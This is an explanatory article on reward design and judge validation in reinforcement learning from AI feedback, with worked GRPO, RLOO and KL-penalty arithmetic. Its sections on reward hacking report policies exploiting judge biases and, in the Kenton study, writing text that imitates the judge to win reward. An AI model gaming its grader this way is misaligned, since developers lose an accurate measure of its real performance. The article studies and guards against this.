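# Reward design and validation in industrial reinforcement learning from AI feedback

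## How an AI judge's score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one AI model (the training judge) grades the outputs of the language model being trained (the policy), and the grades steer the training. Companies use RLAIF for tasks where no program can check an answer and paying people to grade every answer would cost too much, such as summaries, advice, search suggestions and refusals of harmful requests. The judge makes mistakes, and the policy tends to learn them along with the task. Much of the engineering around RLAIF is meant to limit this. Developers check the judge, add rules to its scores, grade the results with a different judge, and watch the training run for signs that the policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes.

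A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining on a large body of text makes the model good at continuing text but leaves it unreliable at following instructions. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that the model may answer a question with more questions, because its training data contains lists of questions. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts with good answers. Good answers are expensive to write. Picking the best of several is much easier than writing one, so in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers, something else grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely.

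### One training step

*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that, in simplified form, uses a model to turn a job seeker's profile into a short search query. SFT has already taught the model the format. A training step begins with a prompt, which here is an instruction plus one profile, such as that of a nurse with eight years in intensive care at a hospital in Leeds. The model, or policy, writes four queries for this profile. Each query is a rollout, and they differ because the model samples from its probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely token.

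For each rollout, a program fills in a prompt for the judge with the profile, the query and a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. The rubric might require that a query match the person's role and seniority, leave out employer names and dates, and stay under seven words. The prompt ends with an instruction to return a whole number from 1 to 5. The program extracts that number from the judge's reply and rescales it, so that 1 becomes −1, 3 becomes 0 and 5 becomes +1. If the policy's output is not in the required format, the program assigns −1 without calling the judge.

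With invented scores, the step looks like this:

| Rollout | Judge's score | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icu nurse | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| nurse leeds general infirmary | 2 | −0.5 | −1.34 | −1.00 |
| senior critical care nurse | 5 | 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| healthcare jobs | 3 | 0.0 | −0.45 | −0.33 |

The last two columns are needed because a raw reward of 0.5 means little by itself. Almost any query might earn 0.5 on an easy profile, while none might on a sparse one. The update therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than a baseline for the same prompt. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another model of roughly the policy's size to predict that baseline. GRPO and RLOO avoid this extra model by using the other rollouts to calculate the baseline.

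Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For the *i*-th of *K* rollouts with reward *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward, but doesn't divide the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that RLOO beat PPO at training language models on human preferences.

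$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The division matters more than it looks. Suppose three queries earn 0.5 and the fourth earns 1. Under RLOO the fourth query's advantage is 0.5, the plain difference. Under GRPO it is 1.73, larger than anything in the table, although the judge separated the queries by a single point. When a group nearly agrees, GRPO magnifies whatever difference is left, whether that difference reflects quality or a slip by the judge. (If all four scores are equal, every difference from the average is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.)

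The update then changes the policy's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO and RLOO normally give every token in a rollout the same advantage. The training signal therefore doesn't identify which word in "senior critical care nurse" earned the 5. The policy learns which words raise the score only through repetition over thousands of profiles.

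One more term holds the policy near its starting point. The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) charges the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the SFT model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the output, π is the policy's probability for that output, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. RLOO subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds a similar term to the training loss. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because without it the model's text loses coherence. But Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models now switch it off.

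### Forms of feedback

The judge in this example scores each output directly. In the original form of RLAIF, the judge instead compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A large set of these preference labels then trains a reward model, a separate network that outputs a number for any single answer, and that number is used as the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) took each label from the probabilities that the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2". It ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because the judges, especially the smaller ones, favoured one position.

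A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it was trained on the early policy's outputs and the newer ones look less and less like them. Developers can retrain the reward model during training, though this takes time. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10 per cent older data.

A prompted judge that scores outputs directly has no such training data to become outdated, but it requires a full model call for every rollout. Lee and colleagues had their judge rate each output from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. This average is a finer signal than a single whole number. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time (56 per cent after a correction for length) over summaries from a policy whose reward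 model was trained on the labels of a judge of the same size. Developers have also made rubrics more specific, and many now use a separate one for each prompt, often written by a model. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest museum artifacts. It marks some criteria as hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and others as principles, such as clear organisation.

Some developers train a generative judge, a language model with extra training in grading that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Several such models, including Prometheus and Auto-J, are public, but Lambert finds that few documented training recipes use them. Lambert thinks a leading general model is usually good enough unless the task depends on private information. That exception could cover many company tasks, where an internal policy document defines a good answer.

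Company systems also use coded checks and user behaviour as sources of reward alongside AI feedback. Code can check some outputs by comparing a final answer with a known one, running tests or counting words. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A coded check gives the same result every time, but it covers only what a program can test. It can confirm that a query has fewer than seven words, but not that the query suits the nurse. The toy example above combines coded checks with AI feedback by running a format check before the judge. For user behaviour, Lambert lists re-rolling an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message as signals of quality. For search queries, the obvious signal would be clicks on the resulting jobs. These signals come from the people the product serves, but people click for many reasons, and the signals exist only once the product is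 in use.

### Origins and present use

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term RLAIF. The team at Anthropic wanted an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without collecting human labels for harm. They replaced those labels with about ten written principles. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and the team used the rewritten answers as SFT data. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and the team trained the reward model on these comparisons and on human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

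Bai and colleagues had mixed AI and human labels, so their result could not show how the two compare. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared them on three tasks. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model's summaries 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. On harmlessness the policy trained on AI labels did better, with 88 per cent harmless responses against 76. Part of the gain over SFT in summarisation came from length, since both policies wrote longer summaries and raters tend to prefer those. Correcting for length lowered the summary figures to 59 and 61 per cent, which left the two policies about as close as before but reduced their advantage over SFT.

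The most obvious reason to use the method now is price. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic data at fixed budgets. It estimated the cost of a human-labelled example at about 1.30 dollars, based on an earlier project's crowdworker bill, and measured a cost of one to two cents for an example that a model both wrote and labelled. Human data never beat synthetic data at budgets of up to 1,000 dollars. On helpfulness, it did so only at 13,000 dollars, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, it never did. The study trained its models with direct preference optimisation, which learns from labelled pairs without rollouts or a reward model, so the result is evidence about the value of the labels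 and only indirectly about RLAIF. The study also used an AI judge to decide which data gave better results, although the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than that. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and one pass through that pool would produce 9.2 million outputs to score. People could not keep pace with the training run at any price. A written rubric is also quick to change. When a company alters its policy on what counts as a good query, it can edit the judge's prompt instead of collecting new human labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think RLAIF could become the dominant way to train models on tasks that have no checkable answer.

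Companies still use human labels, and many regard theirs as a major advantage over competitors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. This trade is awkward for reinforcement learning because noise tends to average out over thousands of rollouts, while training follows a consistent bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI does. It therefore matters how closely the two probabilities match and how any mismatch affects the policy.

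### Reward hacking and overfitting

Suppose the judge in the running example scores any query containing the word "remote" one point too high. Sooner or later, a rollout will contain that word. In a group where the other three queries each receive a reward of 0.5, this one receives 1, and its advantage is 0.5 under RLOO or 1.73 under GRPO. The update makes the policy more likely to use "remote", so the word appears more often in later groups. Eventually the policy adds it to every query, including the one for the intensive-care nurse.

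The KL penalty may not prevent this. If the starting model wrote the word 5 per cent of the time and the policy now always writes it, the logarithm in the formula is about 3. At a β of 0.05, the value Lee and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.15, while the judge's error adds 0.5. A useful new habit that was equally rare at the start would receive the same penalty, because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, regardless of quality.

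This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. It resembles overfitting, but the usual test for overfitting, scoring the model on held-out examples, misses it. An overfitted model has in effect memorised its training profiles, so it does well on those and badly on held-out ones. Adding "remote" raises the score on held-out profiles too, because the same judge, with the same error, grades them. The model has generalised but the measure is wrong, whereas in overfitting, as Lambert explains, the measure is sound and the model fails to generalise.

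Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared reward with accuracy on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. In the plain RLAIF arm of their experiment, a weaker judge with fixed weights decided whether each solution was correct. They used the known answers only for measurement, not for training. On problems outside the training set, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less often. The policy's solutions had begun to include text imitating the judge or an imagined critic. About 90 per cent of its outputs did this by 30 per cent of the way through training.

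They then cut the training data to a fifth, which should make overfitting worse. When the reward came from the known answers, training reward rose faster and reward on new problems fell well behind. When the reward came from the judge, the gap widened only a little. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy's skill at convincing a judge generalises more easily than its skill at solving mathematics. They conjecture that this is because a judge's weak spots stay the same from question to question, while the skills needed for mathematics change. Close agreement between training reward and held-out reward can therefore occur even when a policy has learned mostly to fool its judge.

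Anyone who relies on RLAIF therefore has three questions to answer:

- **Is the judge right?** It has to be right about the outputs the policy will produce late in training, and a single accuracy figure may not settle that. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models for summaries, and the one that agreed less often with held-out human preferences (74.2 per cent against 77.9) produced the better policy.
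- **Can its errors be fenced off?** The same team noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, suspected reward hacking, and removed the characters with a few lines of code. That works for an error someone has already seen and can describe to a program.
- **Would anyone notice the exploitation?** The reward curve, on training prompts and new ones alike, goes up either way.

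## What theory says about constraining an imperfect reward

How much harm a judge's error does depends largely on whether it recurs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a judge gives to output *y* for prompt *x* as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the quality the developer wants. *B* is the judge's systematic bias, the part of the error that correlates with some feature of the output, such as a favoured word. The last term, ε, is noise that varies between gradings and averages zero. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training in which the average of *B* rises while the average of *r*_true stays flat or falls.

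### Why bias builds up and noise mostly doesn't

Take the judge that scores any query containing "remote" one point too high, which adds 0.5 to the reward. Let *p* be the probability that the policy includes the word, and let θ be the log-odds of *p*. In the simplest possible model, training adjusts only θ, and the average score changes with θ at this rate:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{E}[J]}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(\Delta r_{\mathrm{true}} + \Delta B)$$

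Each Δ is the average difference between queries with the word and queries without it. Noise cancels because it averages zero in both groups. Suppose "remote" makes the intensive-care nurse's query slightly worse, so Δ*r*_true is −0.1, while Δ*B* is 0.5. The bracket is then +0.4, so training makes the word more common and the queries worse, which is reward hacking by the definition above.

A real training run has to estimate these averages from samples. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a comparison of four queries with the word and four without it will typically be off by 0.35, compared with a bias of 0.5. With 10,000 queries of each kind, the typical error falls to 0.007, but the bias does not change.

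The push is also proportional to *p*(1−*p*), so a word that appears in one query in 10,000 gets a push about 475 times weaker than a word that appears in one in 20. A policy may therefore never find a bias that its own outputs rarely trigger. Wang and colleagues planted each of four biases in the judge on two tasks. In two of the eight runs the policy never exploited the bias, and they suggest rarity as the likely reason. The equation gives the direction of the push, but not whether a run will last long enough for it to matter.

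*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that noise can still flip the sign of a rollout's advantage when the real difference from the rest of the group is small. Suppose a query is truly 0.25 better than the average of its group of four, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise is normal and independent between rollouts, the update will push against this good query about 28 per cent of the time. Such mistakes mostly cancel out over a long run, but they slow it down. A judge may also make an arbitrary mistake about one particular text and repeat it on every reading. Across many texts, such mistakes look like noise, but for a policy that keeps producing the same text, the repeated mistake acts as a bias.

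### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty is the most general restraint on all this, because it requires no knowledge of what the judge gets wrong. For each prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Writing the divergence out and collecting terms gives:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

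The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum over all outputs, *Z*(*x*), makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. *Z*(*x*) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a widely used training method on the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. In this view, a biased judge supplies false evidence, and β sets how much weight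 the evidence gets.

For two outputs to the same prompt, *Z*(*x*) cancels. An output with 0.5 more reward than another has its odds against that other multiplied by *e* to the power 0.5/β. With β at 0.1 this is *e*⁵, or about 148. The table applies this to the word "remote", assuming that the reference model writes it in 5 per cent of queries, that it makes no difference to quality, and that the judge overpays it by 0.5:

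| β | Odds multiplied by | Queries with "remote" at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | about 10²¹⁷ | practically all |

Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.001 at LinkedIn, a value at which the optimum hardly depends on the reference model. Such a policy stays near its starting point mostly because training stops long before it could reach the optimum. LinkedIn stopped after about 1,600 steps.

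Raising β weakens the effect of both earned and unearned reward, because the exponent divides their sum by β. At a β of 1, the unearned bonus does little damage, but a query that deserves two more points on the judge's scale, or 1.0 more in reward, gains only a factor of 2.7 in relative probability.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out conditions under which a KL penalty is enough. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If quality has no upper limit, quality and error are independent, and extreme values of both are rare enough, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are more common than that, the penalty can fail completely. A policy can then raise its average reward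 by any amount, with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error. Its typical output is no better than before.

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 cannot make an enormous error, so a bounded score rules out this extreme failure. The reassuring half of the result is harder to claim because it requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. A judge that overrates copied text also violates it, since its error is largest where the quality is low.

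### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which predates most current RLAIF systems. Tracking true quality throughout training with human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy while recording both the proxy score and the gold reward.

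The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One formula covers best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the other covers reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

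The constants *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their peaks came later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Ordinary independent noise could not have caused the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing outputs with a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score. The expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance, so with equal variances half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from outputs unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example,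 a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In the decomposition above, this is a bias that training has pushed the policy towards.

They also found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

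The shape of these curves has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. The newest follow-up adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

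$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; D\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *D* is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Beyond a divergence of about log *M*, further optimisation has nothing real left to find. Data is also a slow remedy, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40 per cent. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted the predicted dependence on *M* closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

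A company with a prompted judge can't use any of these formulas to calculate a safe stopping point. Its judge wasn't trained on a countable set of comparisons, so there is no value for *M*, and nobody has fitted *a* and *b* for its rubric. The gold scores also came from models, so the curves don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and that the curves may break down for stronger ones. The policies of Kenton and colleagues, which wrote text imitating the judge, came closer to such manipulation.

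### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

A developer who knows about a particular error can change the reward itself. Reinforcement learning has long used a version of this called reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. But the added rewards can produce behaviour that never reaches the goal. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its destination. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the destination. One step forwards and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. In an actual experiment in 1998, a simulated bicycle similarly rode in circles around its starting point because its designers had rewarded progress and had not penalised riding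 away.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the condition that prevents this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds to each move from *s* to *s*′ the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. Their theorem is that every policy that was optimal before the change is optimal after it, and vice versa. For the bicycle, a step forwards now earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3, so circling gains nothing. They also proved a converse. Any bonus that does not have this form can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

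The guarantee is of little use when a judge scores a whole answer once. Treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, and each new token as a move. Over an answer of *T* tokens, with γ equal to 1, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials in between cancel. When there is no discounting, the theorem also requires the end state to have a potential of zero. The starting state is the prompt *x*, so what remains is −Φ(*x*), which is the same for every answer to *x*. GRPO and RLOO subtract it out when they compare rollouts. It also drops out of the KL optimum because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, a result Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. Shaping of this kind therefore cannot change which answer scores highest when there is only one score at the end. It might still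 help a system that gives rewards partway through a long task, by making good steps easier to recognise.

### A floor is a correction

A reward floor does change which answer is optimal, and is meant to. Liu and colleagues set the reward to −1 whenever a query copies six consecutive words, or a date range, from the profile. They call this reward shaping "in the classical RL sense", but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it, because the change in reward depends on the answer. If the judge would have given a copied query +1, the floor lowers its reward by 2, which at a β of 0.1 divides the query's odds by *e*²⁰, or about 500 million.

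The developer wants the query suppressed if the judge was wrong about it, but the rule suppresses any good query it catches just as strongly. The case for a floor therefore depends on evidence about the rule, mainly how often the outputs it catches are bad. No theorem provides that evidence, so a developer has to read a sample of those outputs or have a trusted grader score it.

At the optimum, the probability lost by outputs the rule catches goes to all the others. Each of these keeps its old weight, π_ref times *e* to the power *r*/β, while *Z*(*x*) shrinks, so they all become more likely in the same proportion. They include queries that copy five consecutive words, which the rule misses and the judge may still overrate. A floor therefore removes one error from the reward, but the policy can still concentrate on outputs that other errors affect.

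### What group normalisation does to a small error

The choice between GRPO and RLOO affects how hard an error pushes before anyone has fenced it off. Suppose three of four rollouts earn reward *r* and the fourth earns *r* + *m*. The group's average is *r* + *m*/4, so the fourth rollout is 3*m*/4 above it. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\left(\tfrac{3m}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{m}{4}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{4}\,m$$

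When three of four rollouts receive the same reward and the fourth scores higher by a margin *m*, GRPO divides the fourth rollout's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Both are proportional to *m*, so *m* cancels and the advantage is √3, or 1.73, however small the margin is. (Software that calculates the standard deviation with *K* − 1 in place of the group size *K* gives 1.5, which is also independent of *m*.) RLOO gives the same rollout an advantage of exactly *m*. When one rollout outscores *K* − 1 tied ones, its GRPO advantage is √(*K* − 1), or 3.87 in a group of 16. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two, the better output always gets +1 and the other −1.

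Normalisation changes the weight of one group relative to another. This matters more than the absolute size of an advantage, which a developer can compensate for with the learning rate. Under GRPO, a one-point slip in an otherwise tied group outweighs the best query in the nurse's group, where the judge's scores differed clearly (1.73 against 1.34). Under RLOO, the slip counts half as much as that query (0.5 against 1.00).

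How much this distorts training depends on how fine the scores are. With rewards of 0 or 1, the distortion is limited, because a group of up to 16 with mixed results has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5 (*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives the lower figure). On a five-point scale with groups of four, the largest possible standard deviation is about 4.6 times the smallest nonzero one. Finer scores, such as the probability-weighted ratings that Lee and colleagues used, have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied a recommender whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. When one list in a group hits an item that only one of 40 people named, that hit can get the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this 40-fold amplification a worst case. One of its models diverged under this reward, but another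 trained normally with an added control on length.

Experiments on normalisation have had mixed results, roughly as this arithmetic would suggest. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained forecasting models with and without the division, changing nothing else, on scoring rules that reward honest probabilities most. With the division, the models became overconfident and their probability scores got worse, although they picked the right outcome about as often. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between variants in short runs on school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO avoids the effect by leaving out the division. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), but groups with nearly equal rewards remain.

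Normalisation also means that the KL optimum derived above does not apply to GRPO. Halving every reward would halve the exponent in that formula but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO converges to a different policy, which multiplies the reference probability by a function of the expected advantage. The factor of 148 therefore describes RLOO with a KL penalty, at least in the limit, and is only a rough guide for GRPO. Shrinking the judge's unearned bonus would not reduce the advantage it produces under GRPO in a group whose rewards are otherwise tied.

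A floor works differently, because it changes the order of the rollouts. Suppose three honest queries each earn 0.5, and the judge wrongly gives 1.0 to a fourth that copies the profile:

| | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied query, no floor | 1.0 | +1.73 | +0.50 |
| Each honest query, no floor | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.17 |
| Copied query, with floor | −1.0 | −1.73 | −1.50 |
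| Each honest query, with floor | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.50 |

Without the floor, GRPO and RLOO both train the policy to copy, GRPO more strongly. Adding the floor makes both algorithms train the policy to stop copying. Liu and colleagues suspect that this kind of amplification is why GRPO needed a floor at LinkedIn and RLOO did not, though their comparison of the algorithms did not isolate the effect of GRPO's division.

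The reversal requires at least one rollout in the group that isn't a copy. Even if the three honest queries are poor and earn −0.5 each, GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.58 because the copy earns −1. But if the policy has already learned to copy every time, all four rollouts earn −1 and every advantage is zero. A floor added that late provides no signal to change the policy, and only the KL penalty still pulls it back.

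## Measuring whether a judge can be trusted

The equations for bias and noise assume the judge's errors are known. To estimate them for a real judge, developers collect a fixed set of outputs, have the judge grade them, and compare the grades with labels they trust more, usually from people. This test doesn't involve training a policy against the judge, so it takes little compute and is easy to repeat whenever the rubric changes.

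### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure is the share of outputs on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. This share can be high even if the judge can hardly tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a human passes 80 of 100 answers, the judge also passes 80, and they agree on 70:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
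| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the judge had picked its 80 passes at random, it would have agreed with the human on about 68 answers (64 that both pass and 4 that both fail). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, *p*_e, from the observed agreement, *p*_o, and divides by the most that any judge could gain over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.06$$

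A kappa of 1 means the judge and the human agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. The human marked 20 of the 100 answers as bad. This judge caught 5 of them, and picking the same number of answers at random would have caught 4 on average. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the human more often than this one, on 80 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

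Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case where a program using a measure with no correction for chance selected the wrong judge. A model rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the rating prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. Because the reference scores clustered near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the program selected the broken prompt, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

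Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that correctly classifies 90 per cent of good answers and 90 per cent of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are good, but 0.43 when 95 per cent are. A policy that improves during training can therefore lower the judge's kappa even if the judge doesn't change. Reporting the error rates on good and bad answers separately is safer. For a training judge, the share of bad answers it passes matters most, because a policy can learn to produce those answers. In the example above, that share is 15 out of 20.

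### Human agreement as the yardstick

People disagree with each other too, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had three researchers compare 400 pairs of chatbot answers and choose the first, the second or a tie. They dropped one researcher under quality rules set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict on 266 pairs, or 66.5 per cent, with a kappa of 0.48. Their raw agreement was lower than the 70 per cent in the example, but their kappa was far higher because the two, choosing among three verdicts, would agree by chance only about 35 per cent of the time.

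On the 134 pairs where the annotators disagreed, a judge could match at most one annotator, so its average agreement with the two across all pairs could not exceed 83 per cent. The usual test is whether a judge agrees with a person about as often as another person does. The judge that Banerjee and colleagues used to compare human and synthetic data passed this test, and Shopify also compared its judge's kappa with that of its human raters.

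A judge can pass the test and still be a bad source of reward, because an agreement rate does not distinguish noise from a consistent bias. Wahi found that the code judge scored tidy code with serious faults too highly. It gave a service that would run out of memory under load 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It also praised a library as defensive even though the library silently discarded every error. A developer who reads the disagreements one by one will notice a pattern like this.

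### The size and freshness of calibration sets

A developer tunes a judge's prompt on a labelled sample called a calibration set. Wahi tuned the code judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge gave exactly the reference score on 80 per cent of them (12 of 15). With the same prompt, the judge matched the reference score on 51.9 per cent of the full suite (28 of 54). It therefore matched about 16 of the 39 directories outside the calibration set, or 41 per cent.

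Overfitting to the 15 cases probably explains much of the drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers had scored 15 directories, while the reference scores for the other 39 came from a model tuned to stay within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The judge may have matched the engineers' scores better than the model's. All the figures come from single runs with one model family.

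Even without any tuning, a judge that matches 12 out of 15 labels has a result compatible with a true match rate between about 55 and 93 per cent. Estimating a rate near 80 per cent to within 5 points takes about 250 labels that nobody used for tuning. If a fifth of those answers are bad, the estimate of the share of bad answers the judge passes rests on 50 cases and can be off by up to 14 points either way. A random sample may therefore contain too few bad answers, and developers can add more on purpose.

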